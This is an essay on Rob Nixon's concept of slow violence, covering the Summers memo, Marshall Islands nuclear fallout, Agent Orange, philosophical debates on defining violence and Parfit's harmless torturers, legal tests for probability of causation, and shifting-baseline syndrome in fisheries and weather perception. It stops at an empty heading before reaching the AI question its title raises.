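# Slow violence: why gradual, dispersed harm goes unseen, and whether a loss of human influence to AI would too

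## What is slow violence?

Slow violence is harm that builds up gradually, often affects people far away or not yet born, and never produces a single dramatic event. Typical examples are pesticides moving up a food chain, rising seas, and soil that stays radioactive after a weapons test. The term comes from Rob Nixon's *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), a literary study of environmental writers, many of them from Africa, the Middle East, India and the Caribbean, and the movements they joined. Nixon hoped people outside universities would use the phrase. He told the academic journal Social Text (2011) that he had wanted something not "too jargony", and guessed that "slow" and "violence" are both among the thousand most common words in English.

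### The definition and its parts

Nixon defines slow violence as "a violence that occurs gradually and out of sight", a "delayed destruction" that spreads across time and space and that people typically do not regard as violence. He is arguing against the everyday notion of violence as something that happens to a body at a particular moment and place. That notion includes a bombing but leaves out a leaking waste dump, even if the dump eventually kills more people.

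The definition combines several properties, and a harm can have some of them without the others. Gradual onset means that the damage arrives in increments, none of which looks like an attack. The increments need not be steady. Nixon thinks slow violence is often exponential, because land that can no longer support people also fuels conflicts that do further damage. Delay is a separate property, since an act that is over in a second can take twenty years to injure someone. Delay matters to Nixon mainly because memories fade. By the time people fall ill, the cause may be out of sight, which makes prevention and compensation much harder to secure.

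Slow violence is also dispersed in space. Wind, water and food carry a poison away from where someone released it, and trade carries waste even further, so the people who profited and the people who get sick may live on different continents. Critics of globalization had long complained that rich countries outsource their pollution to poor ones. In the interview with Social Text, Nixon wanted to add "temporal outsourcing", meaning that the damage falls on a later generation, often in a distant country.

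Harm that is delayed and dispersed tends to have no clear date, and nobody in particular seems to have caused it. Nixon says such disasters "star nobody". His formal definition doesn't require the culprit to be missing, and it shouldn't, because his own best cases have a fairly obvious one. Delay and dispersal also leave casualties uncounted. A death that no one can connect to a war or a factory is left out of its death toll, and planners may then rely on the incomplete toll when they consider the next war or factory.

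Critics have objected to the word "violence", and the geographer Thom Davies has asked to whom such harm is "out of sight". Nixon partly anticipates this question when he writes that this violence seems uneventful "to those who live remote from its attritional lethality".

### Three concerns and a memo

Slow violence is one of the book's three concerns. The second is the environmentalism of the poor, which is what the Indian sociologist Ramachandra Guha and the Catalan economist Joan Martinez-Alier call activism by people who depend directly on the forest, river or farmland under threat, as opposed to the "full-stomach" environmentalism of rich countries. Nixon connects the two by arguing that people without resources are the main casualties of slow violence, and that many of them resist it. He describes a "displacement without moving", in which a community stays where it is but loses the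 soil, water or fish that made the place livable. The third concern is the writer-activist, who tries to make such harm vivid to outsiders.

Nixon attributes the invisibility of slow violence partly to people who gain from it, not only to a weakness of human perception. He argues that companies that profit from inaction pay to spread doubt about the science, and that they "literally buy time" while the consequences remain in the future.

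He opens the book with a document that is supposed to bring all this together. On December 12, 1991, a memo went out at the World Bank under the name of the economist Lawrence Summers, and a one-page version soon reached the press. *The Lawrence Summers Memo* (1991), as that page is known, asks whether the Bank should encourage more dirty industry to move to poor countries, then gives three arguments for doing so. First, economists measure the health costs of pollution by the earnings people lose through illness and death, so a given amount of pollution costs least where wages are lowest. Second, the first increments of pollution probably do little harm, so by this argument the clean air of thinly populated African countries is going to waste. Third, demand for a clean environment rises with income. People will worry much more about a tiny increase in the odds of prostate cancer in a country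 where they live long enough to get it than in one where 200 of every 1,000 children die before the age of five.

Nixon treats Summers's proposal as a plan, and says it discounted Africans as political agents, as long-term casualties, and as people with environmental concerns of their own. He adds that if Summers had proposed invading Africa with weapons of mass destruction, everyone would have recognized the proposal as violent.

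Nixon calls Summers the president of the World Bank, but he was its vice president and chief economist, as Harvard Magazine's *Toxic Memo* (2001) records; the president was Lewis Preston. Within weeks of the leak, Summers told The Harvard Crimson that he had written the memo "using irony", adopting the position of "hard-core economists" to clarify the issues. But Lant Pritchett, a young economist who worked for Summers, later told Harvard Magazine that he had written the memo himself, as a seven-page critique of a draft report on trade. The draft claimed that free trade would necessarily bring environmental benefits to developing countries. Pritchett doubted this and wrote the pollution passage as an "ironic aside" about where that style of reasoning could lead. Summers scanned the memo and signed it. Pritchett says someone with access to it then cut away the context and leaked the rest.

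Both versions come from the people with most to lose if the memo is read literally, and they disagree about who wrote it. The leaked page doesn't settle whether the memo was ironic either. It ends with the remark that the moral and social objections to exporting pollution would work about as well against every Bank proposal for liberalization, which could be a jab at the Bank or a defense of the logic. Nixon also says Summers outlined a further benefit, that exporting waste would quiet environmental campaigners in rich countries, but the leaked page contains nothing about campaigners.

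So the memo is poor evidence that anyone at the Bank meant to ship toxic waste to Africa. It better illustrates how a standard way of pricing harm can leave a casualty almost uncounted. If the cost of an illness is only what the patient would have earned, a slow death in the poorest country costs very little, whether or not the author was joking.

### The Marshall Islands

The Marshall Islands, a group of Pacific atolls where the United States carried out 67 known nuclear tests, are a harder test of Nixon's definition. Nixon dates the series from 1948 to 1958, but it began in July 1946 with two bombs at Bikini Atoll, according to the UN human rights office (OHCHR) in *Addressing the challenges and barriers to the full realization and enjoyment* (2024). OHCHR puts the combined yield at about 7,232 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The largest test, Castle Bravo, on March 1, 1954, yielded 15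 megatons, roughly a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb.

The case belongs in the book because of the aftermath of the explosions, which were themselves sudden and spectacular. Fallout from Bravo blew toward several inhabited atolls, where children reportedly played in debris that looked like snow. The US government took two to three days to evacuate Rongelap. It never evacuated Ailuk, because it judged the effort too great relative to the potential health risks. In 1957 it declared Rongelap "perfectly safe for human habitation" and noted that the returning islanders would supply valuable data on radiation in human beings. They lived there until 1985, when they asked to leave because they feared the lingering radioactivity. In 1968 the government announced that people could return to Bikini, and some did. Later tests found rising levels of cesium-137 in their bodies, and in 1978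 they had to move out again.

The casualties have been hard to count, as Nixon's account would predict. Between 1993 and 1997, Takahashi, Schoemaker and colleagues (2007), in *The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure from Nuclear Weapon Testing*, screened 3,709 Marshallese born before the Bravo test, 60% of those still alive, and diagnosed 30 thyroid cancers. Because the screening began 39 years after the blast, it could not include anyone who had died in between. RNZ's *Marshall Islands nuclear legacy* (2025) describes a report by Arjun Makhijani of the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, which found that researchers had never properly studied many of the health problems islanders had raised for decades, making a clear understanding of the tests' effects impossible. Some of the evidence exists only as testimony. ICTJ's *UN Rights Council Examines Nuclear Legacy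 Consequences in the Marshall Islands* (2024) reports that islanders told the UN office of miscarriages, stillbirths and infants born with translucent skin and no bones, whom some of them call "jellyfish babies". Nixon writes that such births continued well into the 1980s.

The legal settlement shows how delay can make redress harder to get. Under an agreement that accompanied the islands' new compact with Washington in 1986, the Marshallese accepted a full settlement of all claims, "past, present and future". A Nuclear Claims Tribunal later assessed claims at more than $2.3 billion, but the trust fund was $150 million, and OHCHR reports that no claimant has received full compensation. The agreement allows the islands to ask for more if injuries come to light that nobody could reasonably have identified at the time. They did so in 2000, citing newly declassified information, but a State Department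 working group decided the request did not meet the criteria, and Congress has not acted on it.

The United States regards the matter as closed. It has put its payments to affected communities at about $850 million in one statement and more than $600 million in another. The Department of Energy says that present dose rates are below the international safety standard of 100 millirem a year. Some of the plutonium in the environment has a half-life of 24,000 years. The UN office does not accept that the claims have been justly settled. Reuters' *UN urges more US action on Marshall Islands nuclear legacy* reports that in October 2026 the office called on Washington to provide healthcare and declassify its records of the tests.

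In this case, we know who was responsible, but it is hard to show that a particular person's cancer came from a particular test, and it gets harder with every year that passes without a study.

### Agent Orange

The same problem appears in Vietnam, where US forces sprayed the herbicide Agent Orange during the war. Nixon objects to the time frame in a 2003 New York Times editorial which, as he quotes it, said that "during our dozen years there" the United States killed or helped kill at least 1.5 million people. Agent Orange contained dioxins, toxic compounds that accumulate in the fatty tissue of animals such as ducks and fish and become more concentrated at each step up the food chain (biomagnification). People who eat those animals take in the dioxins long after the spraying ended. By Nixon's account, hundreds of thousands of people survived the war and then died slowly from Agent Orange,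 and the afflicted include thousands of children born decades after the fighting stopped.

He cites a 2002 study in which the environmental scientist Arnold Schecter found dioxin levels in the blood of Bien Hoa residents at 135 times those in Hanoi, far north of the spraying. He also cites an Institute of Medicine committee that had linked seventeen medical conditions to the herbicide and in 2009 found new evidence for two of them, Parkinson's disease and ischemic heart disease.

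The blood samples show exposure, and the committee's findings connect exposure to disease. Neither gives a death toll, so the "hundreds of thousands" needs further evidence. But Nixon's complaint about the editorial doesn't depend on that figure, because a count that stops when the troops leave wrongly puts later deaths at zero.

### Carson, Galtung and the case for a new term

The American marine biologist Rachel Carson described harm of this kind before Nixon did. In *Silent Spring* (1962), she explained how DDT and other pesticides drift, accumulate and kill long after anyone has sprayed them, which she called "death by indirection". To show how little people had understood this before her, Nixon cites Frantz Fanon, the theorist of colonial violence. Only a year earlier, Fanon had used a spray gun full of DDT as an approving metaphor for what the colonized should do to the "parasites"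 of the colonizers' church. Carson had already recognized that the harm was delayed and dispersed, but Nixon told Social Text that she could not have foreseen the later pace and scale of globalization, which made it easier to move the harm to another country.

Slow violence is closely related to structural violence, a term the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung introduced in 1969 for avoidable harm caused by social arrangements rather than by any one person. If poor people die younger because they cannot pay for a doctor, Galtung would call it violence even if there is no attacker. Nixon says that he, too, wants to widen the concept of violence.

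Nixon distinguishes slow violence from structural violence by how it unfolds over time. Galtung described structural violence as "essentially static" and compared it to tranquil waters. Nixon wants a word for harm that moves and grows, and in which years separate the injury from its cause. Death rates among rich and poor on a single day can reveal structural violence, but to see the harm to an atoll that has become uninhabitable, someone has to know what the place was like before.

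Slow violence and structural violence overlap a good deal, and Nixon allows that slow violence may include forms of structural violence. For example, the national debts that, in the Kenyan activist Wangari Maathai's view, keep poor countries from looking after their environment could count as either. It is also a little unfair to hold Galtung to one metaphor, since Nixon acknowledges that the theory has been modified. Still, the difference in emphasis matters for anyone trying to get the harm noticed. They can point to an unjust arrangement as it stands, but to expose a slow change they need a record of the past. In places like Rongelap, that record is often incomplete, secret or held by the party that did the damage.

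The same reasoning applies beyond the environment, and Nixon mentions post-traumatic stress and domestic abuse as further cases. A broken nose is evidence a court understands. Withholding food, medical treatment or human company over a long period can also endanger a life, but there is no single blow to describe, and a locked door leaves no visible wound. Later scholars have applied the phrase to housing and borders, where harm also tends to come from waiting, deprivation and wear.

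## Can harm be violence when no one can name the culprit or the victim?

Philosophers disagree about whether slow harms are violence. The word fits awkwardly because so many people may contribute to a slow harm that none of them seems to have caused it, and because often nobody can tell which of the sick would have stayed healthy without it.

### The case for a broad concept

In *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research*, Galtung (1969) makes the best-known argument for using the word broadly. He considers violence present when some influence keeps people's physical or mental condition below what it could have been, given the knowledge and resources of the time. A death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century was not violence, because probably nobody could have prevented it, but one in 1969 was, because doctors had the means to. Earthquake deaths did not yet count, in his view, but they would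 if people learned how to avoid them.

This test doesn't require an attacker. Galtung thought people notice personal violence easily because it has the structure of a simple sentence with a subject, a verb and an object, such as "a husband beats his wife". He also counted it as violence when a million husbands keep a million wives in ignorance, though no such sentence describes what happens to each of them. No one has to intend the harm, either. He warned that an ethics directed only against intended violence risks "catching the small fry and letting the big fish loose".

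Galtung said he defined violence so broadly because he understood peace as the absence of violence. If violence meant only deliberate injury to the body, a society could let people starve and still count as peaceful, and peace researchers would have no reason to study it. Nixon widens the word for a similar reason. He hopes people will react to slow harm as they do to an attack.

The weak point of the test is the idea of a potential condition. Galtung called it "highly problematic" when applied to minds rather than bodies, and he fell back on consensus. Too little literacy counts as violence because almost everyone values literacy, but too little Christianity does not. The test also implies that violence can increase without anyone being treated worse, which Galtung accepted. Suppose a laboratory finds a cheap cure for a fatal disease, and governments could distribute it at once but don't.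 Deaths from the disease would now count as violence, though before the discovery they were misfortunes. Many people would call the failure to distribute the cure a grave injustice but hesitate to call it violence.

Nixon's main examples are less vulnerable to this objection. Galtung distinguished between withholding the means of a good life and destroying them, which he called direct violence. Someone who contaminates an atoll destroys something, however long the injuries take to appear. A reader could consistently reject Galtung's tuberculosis example and still agree with Nixon about Rongelap.

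### The case for a narrow one

Bufacchi (2005), in *Two Concepts of Violence*, divides definitions of violence into two groups. "Minimalist" definitions treat it as an intentional act of excessive or destructive force, while "comprehensive" ones treat it as a violation of rights. A bombing is violent under both. A leaking dump may violate the rights of everyone who drinks the water, which would make it violent under the comprehensive definition. It would not be violent under the minimalist one if the owner only wanted to save money on the lining, because the owner used no force and did not intend to hurt anyone.

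The Australian philosopher C. A. J. Coady (1998) defends a narrow definition of violence in his encyclopedia entry *Violence*. He objects that wide definitions, such as structural violence, include too much. If a hospital closure, an unequal school system and a massacre are all violence, people who hear the word learn little about what happened and may stop reacting to it.

Coady also complains that wide definitions build too much moral disapproval into the word "violence". He thinks people should argue directly about whether some violence is permissible, for example in self-defense or in an uprising against a tyrant. Defining violence as a violation of rights settles that question in advance. He is harsher in his 2008 book, *Morality and Political Violence*, where he suggests that Galtung's views are "either muddled or mischievous" (quoted in Australian Book Review's review of the book).

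Finlay, in *The concept of violence in international theory*, also defends a narrow concept. He wants to preserve the assumptions in the ethics of war that violence differs from other ways of harming people and is especially hard to justify. The definition also matters in practice, because most people think they may use some force to defend themselves against violence. McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, considers what victims may do to a large number of people who would each inflict a small harm on them. Anyone who calls air pollution violence has to answer a similar question, and presumably doesn't want to conclude that residents may attack commuters whose cars each add a little pollution.

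*Structural Violence*, a direct reply to Coady's book, argues that a careful reading of Galtung undercuts each of the criticisms. Galtung certainly foresaw the worry about dilution. He said he would sometimes write "social injustice" so as "not to overwork the word violence". He also sorted violence along six dimensions, including whether anyone acts and whether anyone intends the result, so his broad concept still lets people distinguish a massacre from a hospital closure. But if "social injustice" describes the same condition, it is less clear what a researcher gains from the stronger word, apart from its effect on an audience.

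Bufacchi defines violence as a violation of integrity, a definition that *Violence* (2019) places between the narrow and broad ones. It seems to suit slow harm fairly well, since a toxin can damage the integrity of a body without a blow. Frazer and Hutchings, in *Violence and Political Theory*, would rather political theorists stopped looking for a determinate definition of political violence.

The minimalist conception is strongest on intention. People distinguish between someone who wants to cause an injury and someone who causes it by accident, and a vocabulary that hid this difference would be worse. But many slow harms fall in between. Nobody wants the victims to fall ill, yet someone knows that they probably will and carries on. Ethicists have long disagreed about whether such a person "intends" the illness. A supporter of the minimalist conception who says yes will have to count many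 of Nixon's cases as violence.

### The harmless torturers

A missing culprit is a separate problem from missing intent, because people can act with the worst intentions and yet each seem to harm no one. The British philosopher Derek Parfit invented a case to show this in a 1984 book and returned to it in an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988).

In the "Bad Old Days", each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns the switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference any single turn makes, but after a thousand turns the pain is severe. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, but each torturer can now truthfully say that no victim would have noticed if he had stayed at home.

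Parfit's draft adds a more familiar version, the Harmless Polluters. In a city like Los Angeles, many drivers fail to repair the purifiers on their exhausts. Many people suffer as a result, but no single driver makes a perceptible difference to any of them.

The torturer's excuse depends on the assumption that a pain cannot get worse unless the person in pain could notice. Parfit showed what follows from this with an example about thirsty men and drops of water, and the same reasoning applies to the switches. If the assumption is right, each turn leaves the pain no worse than it was before. If "no worse than" is also transitive, meaning that it carries over from each step to the next, then the pain after a thousand turns is no worse than after one, which is absurd. So either pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, or these comparisons are not transitive. Parfit thought the first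 was true.

His 1984 book offered an answer that works either way. An act that harms no one on its own can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Each torturer acts wrongly because his act is part of a set that causes agony.

The difficulty is saying which acts belong to the set. Parfit stipulates a thousand torturers who all know what the others are doing. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, points out that real cases lack this information. Often nobody has monitored the other acts, and an agent can escape responsibility by claiming that they never happened. Her example is the exposure of about 400,000 American servicemen to fallout from nuclear tests between 1951 and 1962. By her account, the government held that the many other exposures necessary for a perceptible injury had not occurred. Thousands of servicemen or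 their survivors made claims, and according to the 1970s sources she cites, courts had awarded benefits to ten men.

Parfit came to think that the principle was at fault, and not only the evidence. Missing evidence alone would not excuse the torturers, who would be guilty even if nobody had kept a list of their names. In the 1988 draft he writes of his earlier appeal to sets that "the mistake was mine". He argues that the group can include only people whose acts have real, though imperceptible, effects. A man who presses a disconnected button next to the torturers does not belong to the group that causes the pain, whatever else we think of him. But if the effect of each person's own act decides who is in the group, that effect can also explain why the act is wrong, so we don't need to appeal to the group.

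So judging the acts as a set doesn't quite work, and Parfit turns to arithmetic instead. Each torturer adds a thousandth of the full torture to each of a thousand victims. Since 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1, he does as much harm as if he had inflicted the full torture on one person. Parfit calls such cases Glover Pairs, after the philosopher Jonathan Glover, and recommends them as a corrective to our sympathies, which work badly with tiny fractions and large numbers. A driver with a faulty exhaust should imagine all of his pollution falling on one person. Parfit allows that blame may differ, since it can take more brutality to hurt one person badly than to hurt a thousand slightly.

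Philosophers still debate whether a single act always matters in this way, and what, if anything, it does when the harm would apparently be just as bad without it. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) examines the proposal that simply taking part in a harmful practice is wrong. She argues that this proposal can't serve as the foundation for a solution, which must first explain how the individual act can matter to the outcome.

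Shrader-Frechette suggests counting risk instead. A small dose of a chemical may cause no pain, but it can move someone closer to the point where damage begins. On her account, raising a person's chance of injury already harms that person, and investigators can often measure the increase. She cites a 1970s estimate that one rad, an older unit of radiation dose, causes about 0.0002 cancers per person exposed. By that estimate, if 5,000 people each received one rad, about one would get cancer as a result.

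The torturers are obviously violent, even though none of them alone causes noticeable pain, so having many contributors is no reason not to call a harm violence. The difference between the torturers and the drivers is that the drivers don't want anyone to suffer.

### Twenty extra cancers

When harm takes the form of risk, the victim can be as hard to identify as the culprit. Suppose 10,000 people live near a chemical plant, and researchers compare them with 10,000 similar people who live elsewhere. Over twenty years, 50 of the unexposed people get a certain cancer, and 70 of the exposed people do. If the groups are otherwise alike, the plant is responsible for 20 extra cases, or 29 percent of the 70. But the tumors all look the same, so no doctor can tell which patients got cancer because of the plant.

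All 70 patients sue. In most civil cases, a claimant must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. Each can show a probability of only 29 percent, so all 70 lose. The company pays nothing, although it caused about 20 of the cancers.

It would be odd to conclude that nobody had suffered violence just because nobody can name the victims. If someone had deliberately put an untraceable carcinogen in the water, with the same result, the police could never say which patients he had made ill, but they wouldn't doubt that he had attacked the town. The company's case is different if it didn't know it was doing harm or didn't mean to. But if it reads the study and continues as before, it can no longer claim that it didn't know.

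Some courts and compensation boards turn the rule into a "doubling of risk" test. The relative risk is the rate of disease among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people, here 70/50, or 1.4. The excess share of cases is:

(relative risk − 1) / relative risk = 0.4 / 1.4 = 29 percent

This share reaches one half when the relative risk is exactly 2. A claimant whose only evidence is such rates therefore wins if the exposure more than doubled the risk and loses otherwise. In the table, the unexposed group always has 50 cases, while the number among the exposed varies.

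| Cases among 10,000 exposed people | Relative risk | Extra cases | Extra cases as a share of all | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1.4 | 20 | 29% | All 70 lose |
| 100 | 2.0 | 50 | 50% | All 100 lose |
| 101 | 2.02 | 51 | 50.5% | All 101 win |
| 150 | 3.0 | 100 | 67% | All 150 win |

One additional cancer moves the company from paying no one to paying everyone, including 50 people who would have become ill anyway.

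Compensation cases use this kind of reasoning. *Probability of causation for occupational cancer after exposure to ionizing radiation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports that the US National Institutes of Health first estimated the probability of causation for radiation-related cancers in 1985, and that Korea has calculated it in compensation cases since 2005. *The work-relatedness at a case of acute lymphoblastic leukemia* describes one such assessment, for a radiation oncologist with leukemia. The assessors estimated his dose at 6.08 to 12.16 millisieverts, based on the number of patients he had treated, the length of the treatments and measurements of radiation in the workplace. They counted radiation as a cause only if the probability was above 50 percent.

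### Why 29 percent is only a minimum

Many epidemiologists think this calculation contains a mistake. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, says experts commonly and mistakenly equate the excess share of cases with the probability of causation, and that judges and legislators have built this error into precedents and laws. He developed much of the argument in earlier papers with the epidemiologist James Robins.

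The mistake is ignoring timing. As *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* explains, courts regard an exposure as a cause if, without it, the disease would have happened later or not at all. But a simple count of cases leaves out disease that would only have happened later. If the plant gives a woman cancer at 55 that she would otherwise have had at 65, and the study covers both dates, she counts as one case with or without the plant. She therefore adds nothing to the excess, although she lost ten healthy years.

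*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* reduces the problem to two exposed people and their imaginary unexposed twins. Exposure kills the first person during the study, and that person's twin dies later, but still before the study ends. The second person and their twin both survive. One exposed person and one unexposed twin have died, so the relative risk is 1 and the excess is zero. Yet exposure brought forward the only death among the exposed, and the true probability of causation for that death is 100 percent.

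So if the study is sound, the chemical plant in the example harmed at least 20 patients. It may also have hastened some or all of the other 50 cancers. The probability that it harmed a typical patient is therefore between 29 and 100 percent, and the totals alone can't narrow that range. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smokers with lung cancer, reaches the same conclusion. A relative risk above 2 implies a probability above 50 percent for a claimant who is typical of the people studied, but a relative risk below 2 does not imply a probability below 50 percent.

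The claimant has to prove the case, so a defendant could fairly reply that "the plant might have hastened it" proves nothing. Many scientists have endorsed the doubling test, and it is reasonable if the exposure only adds new cases and never speeds up ones that would have occurred anyway. But a court that dismisses every claim below a relative risk of 2 is treating a minimum as the best estimate. It would do better to consider the rates together with what else is known about the patient, such as the dose, the age at diagnosis and other likely causes.

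### Paying in proportion to risk

Courts could also replace all-or-nothing awards with liability in proportion to risk, under which every patient would receive the full award multiplied by the probability that the defendant caused the illness. If a full award were $700,000, each of the 70 patients would get two-sevenths of it, or $200,000. The company would pay $14 million in total, the same as full awards for 20 people.

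That makes the total payment roughly right but the individual payments wrong. Fifty people may receive money for cancers the plant had nothing to do with, while 20 receive less than a third of what they are owed. If the plant also hastened some of the other cancers, $14 million is too little. Still, the company pays roughly the cost of the harm it caused, which it would not do under the "more likely than not" rule at any relative risk of 2 or less.

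A different kind of proportional payment helps when the victims are known and the culprit isn't. Shrader-Frechette describes a Michigan case in which people injured by the drug diethylstilbestrol (DES) sought damages from its makers, but nobody could trace a particular injury to a particular manufacturer. By her account, the court held all the companies that had sold DES in the state liable in proportion to their market shares, so a company with 30 percent of sales would pay 30 percent of the damages.

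Courts could in principle combine the two methods. If ten identical plants had polluted the same town, each might owe a tenth of two-sevenths of every patient's losses, or about 2.9 percent.

If risk itself is a harm, as Shrader-Frechette proposes, people can be compensated before anyone falls ill. Each of the 10,000 people near the plant bears an extra risk of 0.2 percentage points, and the same $14 million divided equally among them would be $1,400 each. She notes that dangerous jobs similarly tend to pay more than comparable safe ones. But workers can ask for higher wages only if they know about the danger, and people who live downwind or are born later are in no position to negotiate.

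Calculating any of these payments requires an estimate of the extra risk, so someone must have counted the cancers among exposed people and found a similar group to compare them with. The thyroid screening in the Marshall Islands came too late for a full count.

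## Why do people fail to notice gradual decline?

People notice change by comparing the present with the past, and without a record, they rely on memory. When harm is slow, their memories may begin after most of the damage has happened. Ecologists call the result shifting baseline syndrome, in which people treat the conditions they first knew, or recently knew, as normal and don't count earlier losses.

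### Two ways to forget

The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly coined the term "shifting baseline syndrome" in a one-page note in 1995. He observed that each generation of fisheries scientists judges change against the size and mix of fish stocks when its members began their careers. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have shrunk, and the newcomers take the smaller stocks as their baseline. Even a careful scientist who has measured the decline since 1970 can know nothing about the decline before it. Pauly thought his colleagues should make more use of old accounts of abundance, which they tended to dismiss as anecdotes.

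In 2009, Papworth and colleagues distinguished two forms of shifting baseline syndrome. In generational amnesia, younger people don't know what a place was like before their time. In personal amnesia, people who saw the earlier conditions forget them and believe that things were always as they are now. An old fisher's stories can help with generational amnesia only if the fisher still remembers the earlier conditions.

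The geographer Jared Diamond describes "creeping normalcy" in *Collapse* (2005), his book on why past societies failed. People accept a large change, he argues, because it comes in small steps, none of them big enough to object to. The steps are also hard to see because ordinary variation from year to year obscures a slow trend.

People usually illustrate the failure to notice gradual decline with the story of a frog that sits in a pot of water while someone slowly heats it to boiling. A real frog will get out once the water becomes uncomfortable, if it can. Researchers have tested whether people behave like the frog in the story.

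### A stock that shrinks by 2 percent a year

Suppose a fish stock shrinks by 2 percent a year. After 50 years it has lost 64 percent, because 0.98^50 = 0.36. Someone who compares it then with the stock five years earlier sees a loss of only about 10 percent (0.98^5 = 0.90), while a comparison with 25 years earlier shows a loss of about 40 percent.

The person with the five-year memory would have seen the same 10 percent loss in year 10, when the stock was still at 82 percent of its original size. The total loss keeps growing, but the part this person can see stays the same. Something similar happens when one generation of fishers replaces another. Here are three fishers who each work for 25 years, with the original stock set at 100:

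| Career | Stock at the start | Stock at the end | Loss during the career | Loss since year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 0 to 25 | 100 | 60 | 40% | 40% |
| Years 25 to 50 | 60 | 36 | 40% | 64% |
| Years 50 to 75 | 36 | 22 | 40% | 78% |

All three could truthfully report the same loss, but if each wanted to restore the stock to its level when they started, the first would aim for 100 and the third for 36.

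Real catches also vary from year to year. Suppose they typically fall about 20 percent above or below the trend at random. A fisher who compares this year's catch with the catch five years ago will see an increase about 36 percent of the time, even though the stock has shrunk by a tenth. If the comparison is with 25 years ago, that happens less than 4 percent of the time. So a fisher with a long memory sees a bigger decline and is less likely to blame it on bad luck.

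### Fishers and photographs

Fishers' memories roughly fit the pattern in the table. Researchers surveyed three generations of fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California about what they had caught. Old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. Although people who remembered plenty of large fish were still alive, few young fishers realized that large species had once been common or that the sites close to shore had been productive.

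Older fishers would report bigger grouper records even from a stable stock, because they have had more chances at a lucky day in fifty years than young fishers have had in five. They may also exaggerate. Neither effect seems likely to explain a 25-fold difference, but what the young fishers didn't know is better evidence of generational amnesia than the difference in catches.

Beginner fishers in the Brazilian town of Arraial do Cabo made the same kind of mistake. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports that 73 percent of older beach seine fishers, who haul their nets in from the shore, recognized one species of shark as overexploited, while beginners thought it was naturally rare. As the prized species declined, the fishers turned to species that earlier crews had ignored or used as bait. These are now among the main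 targets, so a newcomer would see a working fishery and take its catch as normal.

Old photographs can show what people used to catch without relying on anyone's memory. *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys* (McClenachan, 2009) uses photographs of charter boat passengers in Key West, who posed after each trip beside a board displaying the day's largest fish. A professional photographer took these pictures from 1956 to 1985, and McClenachan took her own in 2007. The boards had stayed the same size, so she could use them as a scale to measure each fish's length and then estimate its weight.

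She measured 1,275 fish. The average trophy weighed 19.9 kilograms in the late 1950s and 2.3 kilograms in 2007. The average length of the sharks fell from almost two meters to 91 centimeters. The 16 sharks in the earliest pictures included four hammerheads and three great whites, but by 2007 both had disappeared from the boards. Apart from the sharks, the fish were smaller mainly because the boats were bringing in small snappers instead of large groupers. Fishing bans on two of the biggest groupers explain some of this, but the average still fell when she left out every species that boats may no longer catch.

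The photographs show the size of the fish but not what passengers thought of them. McClenachan's closest evidence about the customers is the price of a trip, which did not fall as the fish got smaller. Perhaps passengers were happy with a two-kilogram snapper because they had never seen a 20-kilogram grouper. They may also have been paying for a day at sea and not cared much about the fish.

The case that the experts had a shifted baseline is stronger. McClenachan describes an earlier analysis of reef fish in the Keys from 1979 to 1996, in which several stocks stayed at constant low levels. A manager who looked only at the trend would have seen little change. The oceanographer Jeremy Jackson, McClenachan's adviser, told Aguilera (2009), in *Research Highlight*, that managers "mistakenly assume that what they saw in the 1980s was pristine".

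The 1950s weren't pristine either. Aguilera notes that commercial fishing had reduced the sharks in the 1930s and 1940s, and the large groupers since at least the 1880s. Researchers generally find larger losses the further back their data go. McClenachan cites an estimate that the cod on Canada's Scotian Shelf amount to 4 percent of what lived there in the 1850s. The problem extends beyond fisheries. Scientists once assumed that lead levels were natural when pollution had already raised them.

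### Getting used to the weather

A baseline can also shift within a few years, among the same people. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) uses 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. It counts the tweets that mentioned the weather in each county each week, and compares that week's temperature with the county's 1981–1990 average for that time of year.

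By the 2010s, some counties had warmed much more than others, and a few had cooled at certain times of year. This variation let the researchers test whether people comment less on an unusual temperature after several years of it. They controlled for rain, humidity, cloud cover and the number of Twitter users.

In the coldest quarter of the data, temperatures 3°C below the old average prompted extra tweets at first, but no longer did after more than five such years in a row. Unusual heat in humid places stopped being remarkable even sooner, though that estimate is less precise. Moore and colleagues conclude that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years ago, with the period from two to four years ago counting most.

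People stopped remarking on extreme temperatures that still bothered them. The researchers call this a "boiling frog" effect, though they acknowledge that the frog story is apocryphal. They measured the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather to check whether people were talking about the heat less because they had adapted to it, for example by buying air conditioners. Extreme temperatures made these tweets more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure.

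They then applied the moving baseline to climate projections that assume very high emissions. The United States becomes dramatically hotter over this century relative to 1981–2010, but a typical year is only slightly warmer than people would expect from memory, and 26 percent of years are cooler. People in that future would be much like the fisher with a five-year memory.

Tweets are an imperfect guide to what people consider normal, because someone may know that summers have become hotter and be bored of saying so. The data also cover less than three years, so the researchers inferred how people get used to a temperature from differences between places and seasons, not by following individuals over time. They studied only average temperatures, and they suspect that storms, floods and fires are harder to get used to. People can also judge how the climate has changed from a chart of temperatures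 since 1900, without relying on the weather they remember.

### How strong is the evidence?

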